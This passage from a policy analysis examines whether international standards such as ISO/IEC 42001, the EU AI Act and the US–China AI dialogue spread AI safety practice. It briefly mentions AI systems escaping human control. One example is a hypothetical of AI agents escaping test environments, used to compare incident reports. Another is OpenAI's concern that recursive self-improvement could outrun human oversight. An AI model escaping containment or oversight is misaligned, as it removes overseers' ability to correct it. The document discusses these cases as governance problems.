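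The bias standards show how much an update may have to change. Much of the early work assumed a classification system, such as a program that selects job applicants. Suppose the program selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, and a US rule of thumb treats anything below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. A standard can explain how to calculate this ratio and how to correct the program.

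A chatbot has no selection rate. It may write a reference for one user and a bedtime story for another, and the text may be biased in its tone or in what it leaves out. A result for one version or use may not hold for another.

ISO/IEC TR 24027, published in 2021, treated bias as a special case of inaccuracy. In 2024 SC 42 followed it with ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification on treating unwanted bias. This suggests that early reports can lead to more practical documents. But Roberts and Ziosi question how far the specification applies to language models, even though it came out more than a year after ChatGPT.

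Published standards can be revised. SC 42, for example, is updating its terminology standard to include terms for advanced AI. But a revision has to go back through a committee, and even supporting documents take time. SC 42 did not register a project for guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 until March 2025, nearly 15 months after the standard was published (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO lists no later stage for the project.

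ISO/IEC 42001 has aged better than the work on bias, partly because it names no benchmark, type of model or level of capability. Europe could adopt the 2023 text in 2026 without any sentence looking obviously out of date. But the standard leaves the hardest decisions to the company. A more demanding standard usually has to be more specific, which increases the risk that its rules will be written for systems that are already outdated.

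Some demanding rules would avoid this problem. A standard could require a developer to decide before training which test results would stop a release, to publish the decision, and to hold back any model that produced those results until an outside reviewer was satisfied. An auditor could check that the developer had done so. The tests could change every year, so nobody in 2020 would have needed to predict which capabilities would worry people in 2026.

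Before the public draft appeared, a researcher in the working group could have proposed a rule requiring an outside reviewer. Perhaps somebody did, since the comments are not public. The committee would have had grounds to refuse, because ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit organisations of every size, and an outside reviewer would be excessive for a small firm that uses AI to schedule deliveries. The rule might have belonged in a separate standard for the most advanced developers. Immature science would not have been the obstacle in either case, so that objection is weaker against procedural rules than against tests and metrics.

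### Which issues suit a formal standards body

In their June 2025 paper, Roberts and Ziosi argue that bodies such as ISO should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" issues to organisations that can move faster. ISO would define the general process, such as how a company should organise the evaluation of a model. A consortium or a government institute would supply the technical specification, including the benchmark to use, and could replace the benchmark when it stopped being informative.

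They considered whether newer organisations could displace ISO altogether, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet protocols. Companies had their own reasons to agree on those protocols, which are network standards, but most AI safety standards need outside incentives. ISO may be better placed to provide them, because governments already rely on its standards and established certification schemes go with them.

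The other option is for ISO to speed up, perhaps by using its procedure for adopting texts from outside organisations more often. Roberts and Ziosi think this would still be too slow for AI, and that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

Some interviewees also said that efforts to include more people had slowed the committees down, because newcomers who couldn't attend regularly sometimes reopened nearly settled questions. This complicates Cihon's advice, since a busy AI researcher who attends only occasionally is likely to cause the same problem.

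The proposal fits the record in this section fairly well. SC 42's most durable text is a management standard, and the committee's work on bias ran into trouble when the technology changed. But the interviews behind the proposal covered only fairness, and the two researchers don't claim that fairness represents every area of AI.

Fairness depends heavily on local law and values. One interviewee said that a standard that followed the US 80% rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. Governments probably disagree much less about dangerous capabilities, such as whether a chatbot should help someone make a biological weapon. But methods for measuring these capabilities are newer than methods for measuring bias, which researchers have studied for decades. An international committee might therefore agree on the aim of a standard more easily than it would for fairness, but have more trouble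 agreeing on the test.

The division of labour also needs the two kinds of organisation to work together. In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi found that SC 42's links with the AI safety institutes appeared weak. The institutes were developing the evaluation methods for advanced models that SC 42's standards lacked.

Better links could give the company in the example a test it had not chosen itself, though the company would still need a threshold. A benchmark can measure how often a model succeeds in breaking into a network, but somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable. Many of the interviewees doubted that standards bodies were equipped to settle questions of value. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer sets the threshold unless a law or contract has already set it.

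## Whether standards spread safety practice across borders

Cihon's third premise was that existing trade rules, regulators, buyers and insurers could spread AI safety standards around the world, as they had spread voluntary standards in other fields.

### The two precedents

His most impressive figures are for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. In 2017 there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, and certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. If only one certificate in ten had cost that much, those alone would have cost companies $3.6 billion. So companies will sometimes pay a lot to follow a standard whose benefits go largely to other people.

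ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries in the same year. Cihon adds that Alibaba and Tencent in China had adopted ISO's data security standards, as had Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the United States. This is good evidence that companies in rival countries will use the same standards. But a cloud provider has its own reasons to protect customers' data, since a breach would drive them away. A safety process for frontier AI is more like ISO 14001, because many of the people at risk are not the laboratory's customers.

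ISO first published 14001 in 1996 and 27001 in 2005, so by 2017 they had gained an average of about 17,000 and 3,300 certificates a year, respectively. By the end of 2026, ISO/IEC 42001 had been available for three years, so a low number of certificates would not yet prove that it had failed. But frontier AI may change radically in the time the older standards took to spread.

The evidence is thinner for safety standards, which are the closest match to what Cihon wanted. He found no data on the uptake of ISO's specification for robots that work alongside people. For medical equipment, he could cite only ISO's own claim that the relevant standard had achieved global recognition.

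### Conduct or paperwork

The number of certificates does not show how many companies changed their practices. If 100 companies obtain a certificate, for example, 60 might already meet the standard, 30 might write the required documents and carry on as before, and ten might change how they work. The survey would count all 100 certificates even though only ten companies had become safer.

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones could also mislead, because the 60 careful companies would make the certified group look safer even if the standard had not changed how any company behaved. A fair test would follow companies from before certification until some years after it, and compare them with similar companies that never applied.

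For ISO 14001, Cihon relies mainly on *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a 2006 book by the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski. He cites it for a claim about conduct, that the standard spread sustainable practices to middle-tier firms. He also takes from the book two reasons the standard might work: certification requires regular and intensive audits, and it improves a company's reputation with environmental regulators.

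The second reason may not carry over to AI. An environmental regulator can measure a factory's emissions and so has some idea of whether a certified factory deserves its reputation, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. For ISO/IEC 27001, Cihon gives only the number of certificates and the names of some adopters, which shows how widely the standard was adopted but not whether data became safer.

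His claim that standards can spread a culture of safety, for instance through routine and software prompts, has less support. He adds that campaigners could reward responsible laboratories with better publicity and easier access to talented researchers. But the works he cites for the culture claim are general theories of how institutions shape behaviour, not studies of AI laboratories. To test the claim, researchers would have to find out whether staff raised more concerns after their laboratory adopted a standard, or whether managers became more willing to delay a release. A certificate is not evidence of either change, because a laboratory can pass an audit even if its staff are afraid to use its reporting process.

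### Trade rules

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires member states to base their technical rules for products on international standards where these exist and are effective and appropriate. If a government doesn't, another country can complain and eventually bring a dispute. The agreement also covers laws that predate the standard. If SC 42 published a test for whether household robots fail safely, and a country already required a different one, a foreign manufacturer could ask its own government to challenge that law.

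The agreement does not oblige any country to regulate. It covers products and the processes related to them, so Cihon concluded that it could not spread standards for fundamental AI research. Legal scholars disagree about whether it covers digital products that have no physical form. Alberto Oddenino argues that it could apply to cybersecurity standards, whereas Sam Fleuter classes digital products as services, which would put them outside it. Most customers use frontier models over the internet, so if Fleuter is right, the agreement has little bearing on those models.

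Countries also seldom take these complaints far. Cihon cites WTO figures from 2015 of some 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and six disputes. Few disputes had ended successfully. Observers had long argued that China's national standards for cloud computing and industrial software differed from international ones to help Chinese companies, yet nobody had challenged them under WTO rules.

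Even when the agreement works, it may not favour safety. If the international standard for a product is weak, a country that wants a stricter rule may have to justify it. The agreement allows exceptions for urgent safety or national security problems, which would probably protect a sensible rule about a dangerous AI product, but the country must still notify the WTO immediately and give its reasons.

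The European Union has shown that an international standard can exist without creating much pressure to use it. ISO/IEC 42001 was available from December 2023, but the EU still obtained a separate European standard on quality management for its AI Act. It could argue that the international standard did not suit the Act, or that the agreement does not cover standards for organisations.

### Standards in European law

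Cihon had better evidence that laws cite international standards. Regulations in Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Korea already did so, as did the main treaty on safety at sea. He also thought multinationals were spreading Europe's data protection law abroad. The AI Act is the closest thing to a test of this mechanism for AI.

The Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that select job applicants or assess credit. It presumes that providers who follow a harmonised standard comply with these duties. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission checks that each published standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal.

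The standards were very late. The table draws on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, and on Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After they miss the deadline, the Commission extends it to August 2025, and they miss that too |
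| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | A law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force and postpones the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first harmonised standard to apply under the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for recruitment, credit, education and other listed uses |
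| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

The first standard was cited 41 months after the Commission's request and 18 months after the original deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the main emergency measure, a small group of already active experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. This favored people who had joined early, and a safety researcher who became interested in 2025 would have had little chance of a place.

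Cihon expected the law to speed up the spread of standards, but in this case late standards helped delay the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months. It is dated 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before those duties would have begun. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that lawmakers gave two reasons for the postponement, the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so some systems may never be covered.

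This arrangement could reward obstruction. A company that disliked the Act could send people to the committee to argue over every clause, which might postpone the law's application. The delay is not evidence that anyone did this, since the committee had a hard job and little time. The Omnibus reduces this incentive by setting fixed dates that do not depend on the standards. If the remaining standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to show compliance in some other way.

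The standard that did arrive is narrow. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. The law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. A provider that follows it must still show, for example, that its system is accurate and robust, and the other standards were under development in October 2026. The first standard with legal force under the Act therefore concerns how a company is organised, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

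ISO/IEC 42001 has no such force. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a paper about software that reads emotions from faces, notes that certification to the standard does not automatically mean compliance with the Act. A Japanese company that already holds a certificate may find the European requirements easier to meet, but the law gives it a reason to follow EN 18286 instead. If European law spreads a standard around the world, it will probably be a European one, though nobody can test that until the high-risk duties begin.

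Standards for frontier models are further behind. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties since August 2025 and have risked fines since August 2026. Harmonised standards could give these developers a presumption of conformity too, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. The Commission instead directs developers to a code of practice, which does not give them that presumption. The companies Cihon cared about most therefore cannot yet gain a legal advantage in Europe by following an international standard.

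The Commission accepts that the system is too slow. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes the Commission's October 2026 proposal to cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four. At the four-year pace, a standard requested on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT would have been ready in late November 2026. The proposal would also let companies use some intermediate results to demonstrate compliance before the full standard was finished, which may help more than the shorter timeline. The Commission would also make more use of technical specifications written elsewhere, and in urgent or very specialised cases it would let other standards organisations contribute. The European Parliament and the Council must still consider the plan.

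### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies directly to frontier developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the law's main subjects as developers' safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers. A safety framework is the developer's own account of how it handles serious risks. An international standard can influence the framework if the developer chooses to build on that standard, but two developers could still set very different limits.

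New York has its own law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act. Illinois's SB 315 may create more demand for a common standard, because it provides for annual independent audits from 2028 and auditors need criteria. An auditor could use the developer's own framework, as with ISO/IEC 42001, and report whether the developer had followed it. That would be useful, but a developer whose framework contained few commitments would pass easily. If auditors instead agreed on shared criteria, people could use their reports to compare developers.

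Such criteria could also have effects outside Illinois, since a laboratory is unlikely to train a separate model for one state. A change it made to satisfy an Illinois auditor would probably reach its customers everywhere. This is Cihon's argument about multinationals on a smaller scale. But auditors could take their criteria from a government institute or an industry group rather than from ISO or IEC.

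### Governments and companies as buyers

Governments can require a standard in their purchasing even where they haven't made it law. Cihon notes that EU public bodies must draw on European or international standards, where these exist, when they buy things. An optional WTO agreement on government procurement encourages the same practice elsewhere. Governments also adopt standards for their own operations, as some military bases and towns in the United States and Europe did with ISO 14001.

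A contract can require a standard without requiring suppliers to follow all of it. The US Department of Defense, for example, tells project managers to tailor ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a standard on engineering systems throughout their life, to each project by removing whatever falls outside its scope. This is reasonable for a document meant to cover everything from software to buildings, but it means that two suppliers can both meet the standard after quite different checks. A safety requirement would need protection from such tailoring, especially when a project was late.

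The evidence that governments now favour certified systems when buying AI is poor. In January 2026, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* urged governments and other large purchasers to signal that they would do so. It also presents access to foreign markets and less duplicated compliance work as business reasons to get certified. These are much the same incentives Cihon listed in 2019. The paper argues for using these incentives but does not show that purchasers already do.

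Large companies can put similar pressure on their suppliers. Cihon cites research by Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson on how ISO 9000 quality certificates spread between countries. In AI, a bank that buys access to a model might ask the developer for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the developer might ask its data suppliers for one too. Each contract would extend the standard to another firm, possibly in another country.

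There are some signs of this in professional services. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its Canadian firm had obtained a certificate. One of its partners said that business leaders, boards and regulators were increasingly asking how companies governed their AI, and that certification had given the firm practical experience it could share with clients facing the same questions. KPMG sells advice on AI governance, so the certificate helps it win business whether or not it makes the firm's own AI safer. The announcement is decent evidence that clients ask about governance, but much weaker evidence that the answers affect safety.

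### Liability and insurance

Cihon bases his claim that standards help companies with lawsuits and insurance premiums mainly on a 2018 Cambridge master's thesis, which he wrote with four co-authors, about an EU cybersecurity certification scheme. He also mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer to reduce the liability of companies whose AI systems had been certified. So in 2019 this mechanism was plausible but had no record in AI.

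According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would prove to a regulator, a client or a court that the organisation has a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks. It does not establish that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and the same point appears in the standard for certification bodies. A court might take the certificate as a sign that the organisation was generally careful, but plaintiffs would want to know about the specific system that harmed them.

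If a certified company recorded in its risk assessment that its model could help criminals break into networks, and then released the model anyway, people suing the company could use the record in court as evidence that it knew of the risk. Some lawyers may therefore advise companies to write vague risk assessments, which would make the certificate less useful to everyone else.

Insurers want certificates that predict lower claims. Suppose that uncertified AI companies cost an insurer an average of $100,000 a year each, and certified ones cost $80,000. The insurer could take up to $20,000 off a certified company's premium, so a certificate that cost $15,000 a year could pay for itself. These figures are invented, and a real insurer would need years of claims data to estimate the difference. It may be able to collect enough data on common problems, such as chatbots giving customers wrong information.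 Catastrophes are too rare for that, and the damage could exceed what the policy covers. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve ordinary reliability than to prevent the disasters Cihon feared.

### Who holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

It is hard to say how far ISO/IEC 42001 has spread. *LAAF*, an August 2026 paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the evidence of adoption thin and attributes this to certification under national accreditation schemes having begun only in 2024 and 2025. ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies, until 2025.

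At least one leading laboratory appears to hold a certificate. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online guide, reports that Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, followed by IBM for its Granite models, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. It calls Anthropic's certificate the first of its kind, but this is doubtful and needs confirmation from a better source. The guide also says that certification became credible in the second half of 2025, once ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for auditors, was in place. By this account, Anthropic's auditors did their work before that standard existed, which makes the audit harder for an outsider to judge, though it may still have been sound.

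The four holders show why counting certificates can mislead. Anthropic trains frontier models, whereas an airport mostly uses AI built by other companies. Each applicant also sets the boundary of its own management system, so a customer worried about dangerous capabilities should ask whether a developer's certificate covers the teams that train and test new models.

A second certificate, for the system itself, could fill part of the gap. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* proposes that standards bodies promote certification of both the management system and the product. An assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, suggests what a product check might involve. According to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the catalogue gives detailed criteria for a particular application under six headings, including reliability, and autonomy and control. But each update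 to a system could make the result of such a check worthless, a problem Roberts and Ziosi raised about certifying models.

National preparations show a similar gap between organisation and practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written for the World Internet Conference by a group led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most were relatively strong on institutions and organisation and weaker on safety evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. These results suggest that governments find it easier to set up institutions than to get dangerous models tested. However, the study did not test the effect of standards, and public information may miss confidential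 government work.

By late 2026, organizations in at least three countries held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, if Anthropic, KPMG's Canadian firm and the Singapore airport all count. But the evidence does not show that an international standard has caused any AI safety practice to spread across borders. One example of such evidence would be a laboratory that had no process for pausing a release, introduced one to pass an audit and later used it. Auditors may already have seen such cases, but they and the companies normally keep audit records private. If a few frontier developers published their audit records, with commercial secrets removed, outsiders could learn more about the standard's effect than from any count of certificates.

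## Whether standards helped states to coordinate

Even if a standard changed nothing inside any laboratory, it could be useful by making rival governments more willing to trust one another. Cihon's fourth premise was that shared standards would build such trust. Since 2024, governments have tried to cooperate on AI risks in two settings. The United States joined its allies in a network of testing institutes, and in September 2026 it agreed to a dialogue with China.

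### From a committee to a treaty

In Cihon's argument about trust, rivals first meet in a standards body, agree on definitions and measurements, learn something about each laboratory from its public commitment to the standard, and then negotiate a stronger agreement.

Suppose two countries want to agree that no AI system may carry out research for more than a day without a person checking its work. They have to decide what counts as research, what counts as a check and when the day starts. If a standards committee has already settled these questions, the diplomats can focus on negotiating the time limit. Otherwise, they may sign an agreement that each country interprets differently.

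The third step relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for partial openness. Cihon adds that a later standard could specify how much laboratories should disclose and how. The value of a commitment still depends on what the standard requires. A laboratory that commits to ISO/IEC 42001 tells a rival that it has criteria for acceptable risk, but not what they are.

### The ozone treaties

Cihon cites environmental treaties and nuclear test bans as precedents for the last step, but gives details only for the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not limit any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

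A shared measurement did help states to coordinate under the Montreal Protocol. The protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so 100 tonnes of a chemical with a weight of 0.6 count as 60. A country can meet its limit by reducing its weighted total in whatever way is cheapest, and negotiators didn't need a separate agreement for every chemical.

But some governments acted long before they had a common framework. The United States banned most aerosols containing these chemicals in 1978, and by Cihon's account, American regulation came before DuPont lobbied for a global ban. Two months after the Vienna meeting, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made further delay harder to defend. The weights probably made the protocol easier to write, but they don't explain why countries wanted one. They also came from atmospheric scientists rather than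 a body like ISO.

### Nuclear test bans

Measurement mattered more in the test ban negotiations. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect a secret nuclear test. They concluded that 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, along with some ships, could detect explosions as small as about five kilotons. Formal negotiations on a ban began that October.

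Technical agreement therefore came before the treaty talks, as Cihon's mechanism requires. But Eisenhower and Khrushchev had arranged the scientists' meeting in an exchange of letters that spring, because both were already interested in a ban. The technical agreement then weakened as new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. Their 1963 treaty left underground testing legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them with its own instruments.

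The measurements largely determined what the treaty could cover, though they didn't create the wish for one. The comparison is discouraging for AI because a country can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, but it has no similar way to see what a foreign laboratory is doing with its computers.

### 5G and the fight over standards

Cihon describes how governments took a strong interest in the committee behind 5G, the mobile phone standard. Europe and the United States had used incompatible 3G standards. One standard, LTE, eventually won the market for 4G, and the savings were so large that the industry expected a single global standard for 5G from the start. Companies whose patents became part of that standard would earn the most. Cihon cites an estimate that the American company Qualcomm owned about 15% of 5G patents, and Chinese companies, led by Huawei,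 about 10%.

A hypothetical example shows why rivals still reached an agreement. Suppose countries A and B each have a candidate technology. If both adopt A's, A gets 5 and B gets 3, and if both adopt B's, the payoffs are reversed. If they adopt different technologies, each gets 1. B will fight for its own technology, but if it loses, it still does better by accepting A's and getting 3 than by refusing and getting 1. Neither country therefore has a reason to abandon the agreed standard, even if the meetings are bitter.

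A costly safety process lacks this protection. In the earlier example, each of the two laboratories could gain by dropping the process after both had agreed to it. The success of 5G is therefore good evidence that rivals can share a network standard, but it provides little evidence about whether they would honour an enforced one.

Governments nevertheless treated 5G as a contest. In 2018 the United States stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm. The committee reviewing the deal feared that the purchase would "leave an opening for China to expand its influence" over 5G standards. Cihon concluded that the US government no longer saw international standards work mainly as a way to lower trade barriers.

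He predicted that AI standards would become more political too. China's plans would draw in other governments that wanted a more balanced result, so researchers would get more official support but also face more politics. He added that AI standards were still much less visible than telecommunications standards, which had been through four generations.

Politics soon affected the standards committees. In May 2019, a month after his report, the United States restricted exports to Huawei. IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then lifted the ban within days. Some American companies stayed out of standards discussions that included Huawei because they weren't sure they could legally share technical information there. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed the rule to let them take part, because it had decided that their absence was weakening American influence.

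### American and Chinese policy

The American and Chinese governments had both declared an interest in AI standards by the time Cihon wrote. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order making American leadership on international technical standards a priority and directing NIST to draw up a plan. A Chinese government standards institute had recommended in 2018 that China help write universal principles and standards "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence technology".

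China was also writing its own standards. In January 2018 it set up a national group to work with SC 42 and coordinate 23 national projects on subjects such as computer vision and language processing. Cihon thought national standards gave a country a reason to take part in international work. If its standard is adopted internationally, its companies already have products that comply, while foreign competitors may have to redesign theirs. Other governments then have a reason to join the committee to protect their own companies.

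China has largely continued to develop its own standards while contributing to international ones. In July 2024 its industry ministry set a goal of developing more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and contributing to more than 20 international ones. A compulsory national standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

American policy kept the same general aim across administrations, but its tone became more competitive under Trump. The Biden administration published a national standards strategy in 2023 and a plan for working with other countries on AI standards in 2024. After Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said the center would help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. OpenAI describes CAISI as created under Biden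 and strengthened under Trump. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. On China, this policy is closer to the allied leadership that CSET wanted than to the worldwide standards that Cihon proposed.

The rivalry between the United States and China is harder to see inside SC 42. An American organisation runs the subcommittee's secretariat, and its first chair worked for Huawei. Both countries sent delegates to Singapore in April 2026, despite years of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The objections recorded at the subcommittee's October 2024 meeting don't look like a contest between the two countries either.

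Cihon's prediction has therefore come true more clearly in national policy than in the committee. One reason may be that SC 42's standards require little of companies. A government has no reason to fight over a management standard that lets each company choose its own limits. If SC 42 proposed a capability threshold that would stop a national champion from releasing a model, governments would probably fight over it more as they did over 5G.

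### The network of AI safety institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco, with the United States as host, to launch a network of AI safety institutes. Most members were American allies or close partners, and China was not a member. The network grew out of political statements at international AI summits, and its main purpose was to help the institutes test advanced models in compatible ways.

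The American, British and Singaporean institutes tried this before the launch by testing the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. For example, a model might pass 62% of a set of hacking tasks in one country and 70% in another only because the two institutes worded their instructions differently. If both countries treated 65% as the sign of a dangerous model, only one would restrict it. Sharing results would therefore not be enough to let each country rely on the other's tests.

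This supports the second step in Cihon's mechanism, since cooperation on testing needs agreed measurements. It gives less support to his claim that standards create trust, because these governments trusted one another enough to test a model together before they had a common method. They learned from the exercise why they needed one.

The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute did. By September 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (InfoCom, 2026). The new name describes the technical work more accurately and suits an American administration that is wary of regulation. The network's survival under that administration is modest evidence that governments find joint measurement useful even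 when they disagree about policy.

ISO's standards seem to have played little part in this, which is consistent with the weak links Roberts and Ziosi saw between the institutes and SC 42. Closer cooperation would mean, for example, Japan accepting a British test of a model without repeating it. Joint tests are a step towards that, but they don't oblige any government to accept another's results.

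### The US–China dialogue

Cooperation between the United States and China began differently. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, during the Biden administration, to discuss the risks of AI. In 2026 the two countries took up the subject again as part of trade negotiations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States is open to discussing shared AI risks |
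| Around 19–20 September | Officials discuss AI during the eighth round of trade talks |
| 25 September | After a summit in Washington, the White House announces a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 10 November | Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release |
| 16 November | The US Commerce Department further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips |
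| 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

*Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported Bessent's offer before the September talks. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials picked up where they had "left off in Beijing". China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). So treasury and commerce officials opened this channel while also negotiating tariffs.

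The agreement left most of the technical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the incident channel is meant to keep serious incidents from escalating, but had no start date. The two governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reports that the United States was still preparing its proposal a week later. The leaders had agreed to warn each other before anyone had publicly defined what a warning should be about, which reverses the order of Cihon's steps.

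The United States and China couldn't quite agree on a name either. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the new mechanism the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue. SC 42 had published a common definition of artificial intelligence in 2022, but it could not settle the matter because the choice of name was political.

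Existing standards were also of little use for the subjects Bessent wanted to discuss. These included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, contains no threshold for either danger.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had said the dialogue would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that it would advance the dialogue, and he hoped to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would be close to what the allied institutes do.

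The reported results were narrower. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither a separate session of the dialogue nor an exchange of testing methods. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but also that the two sides had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small border clash would violate the first version of the agreement but perhaps not the second.

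The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The new chip restrictions had come only three days earlier, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw them as a test of the improved relationship. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

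None of these accounts credits a standard, or SC 42, with any part of the agreement. Officials may have consulted people who knew the committee's work, and news reports would probably not mention it. But trade negotiators arranged the talks, the presidents made the decisions, and the key terms remained undefined. Standards work seems to have contributed little to this diplomacy.

For their incident channel to work, the two countries will need a shared list of incidents and perhaps a severity scale. SC 42 could still be useful by drafting these, but its ordinary procedure would take years, and either government could write a shorter list without it.

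### OpenAI's proposal for frontier standards

On 21 September 2026, between the trade talks and the Washington summit, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards for frontier models. OpenAI was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. It warned that people could lose control of research they no longer understood. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, linked the timing of the proposal to the trade talks and to the upcoming United Nations speech by OpenAI's chief executive.

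*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes three areas the standards could cover. The first is progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do autonomously inside a company. The second is human oversight, especially the kinds of automated research that a person should have to check at once. The third is incidents, which companies would sort by a shared scale of severity, keep track of and report.

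Common severity levels would make incident reports from different countries easier to compare. Suppose that two laboratories in different countries each have 40 incidents in a year in which an AI agent escapes its test environment, and that two of the 40 at each laboratory cause damage. One laboratory's government asks only for reports of incidents that cause damage, so that laboratory reports two. The other reports all 40 and looks 20 times as dangerous. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI made a similar argument that different definitions of an incident make it harder for countries to compare risks and respond to them.

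OpenAI wanted CAISI and national industry bodies to lead the drafting of frontier standards, building on the network of AI safety institutes. They would also consult independent experts, academics and the developers of both open and closed models. Constantin does not list ISO or IEC among the bodies involved, although Cihon had recommended their joint committee, SC 42, to the laboratories seven years earlier.

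Under OpenAI's proposal, the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models", and each government would decide whether to put them into law. A company could therefore measure a dangerous amount of autonomous research, report it accurately and carry on, unless its government had attached a consequence to the measurement. The proposal would produce information first and might lead to restraint later. Cihon also relied on governments to give voluntary standards force.

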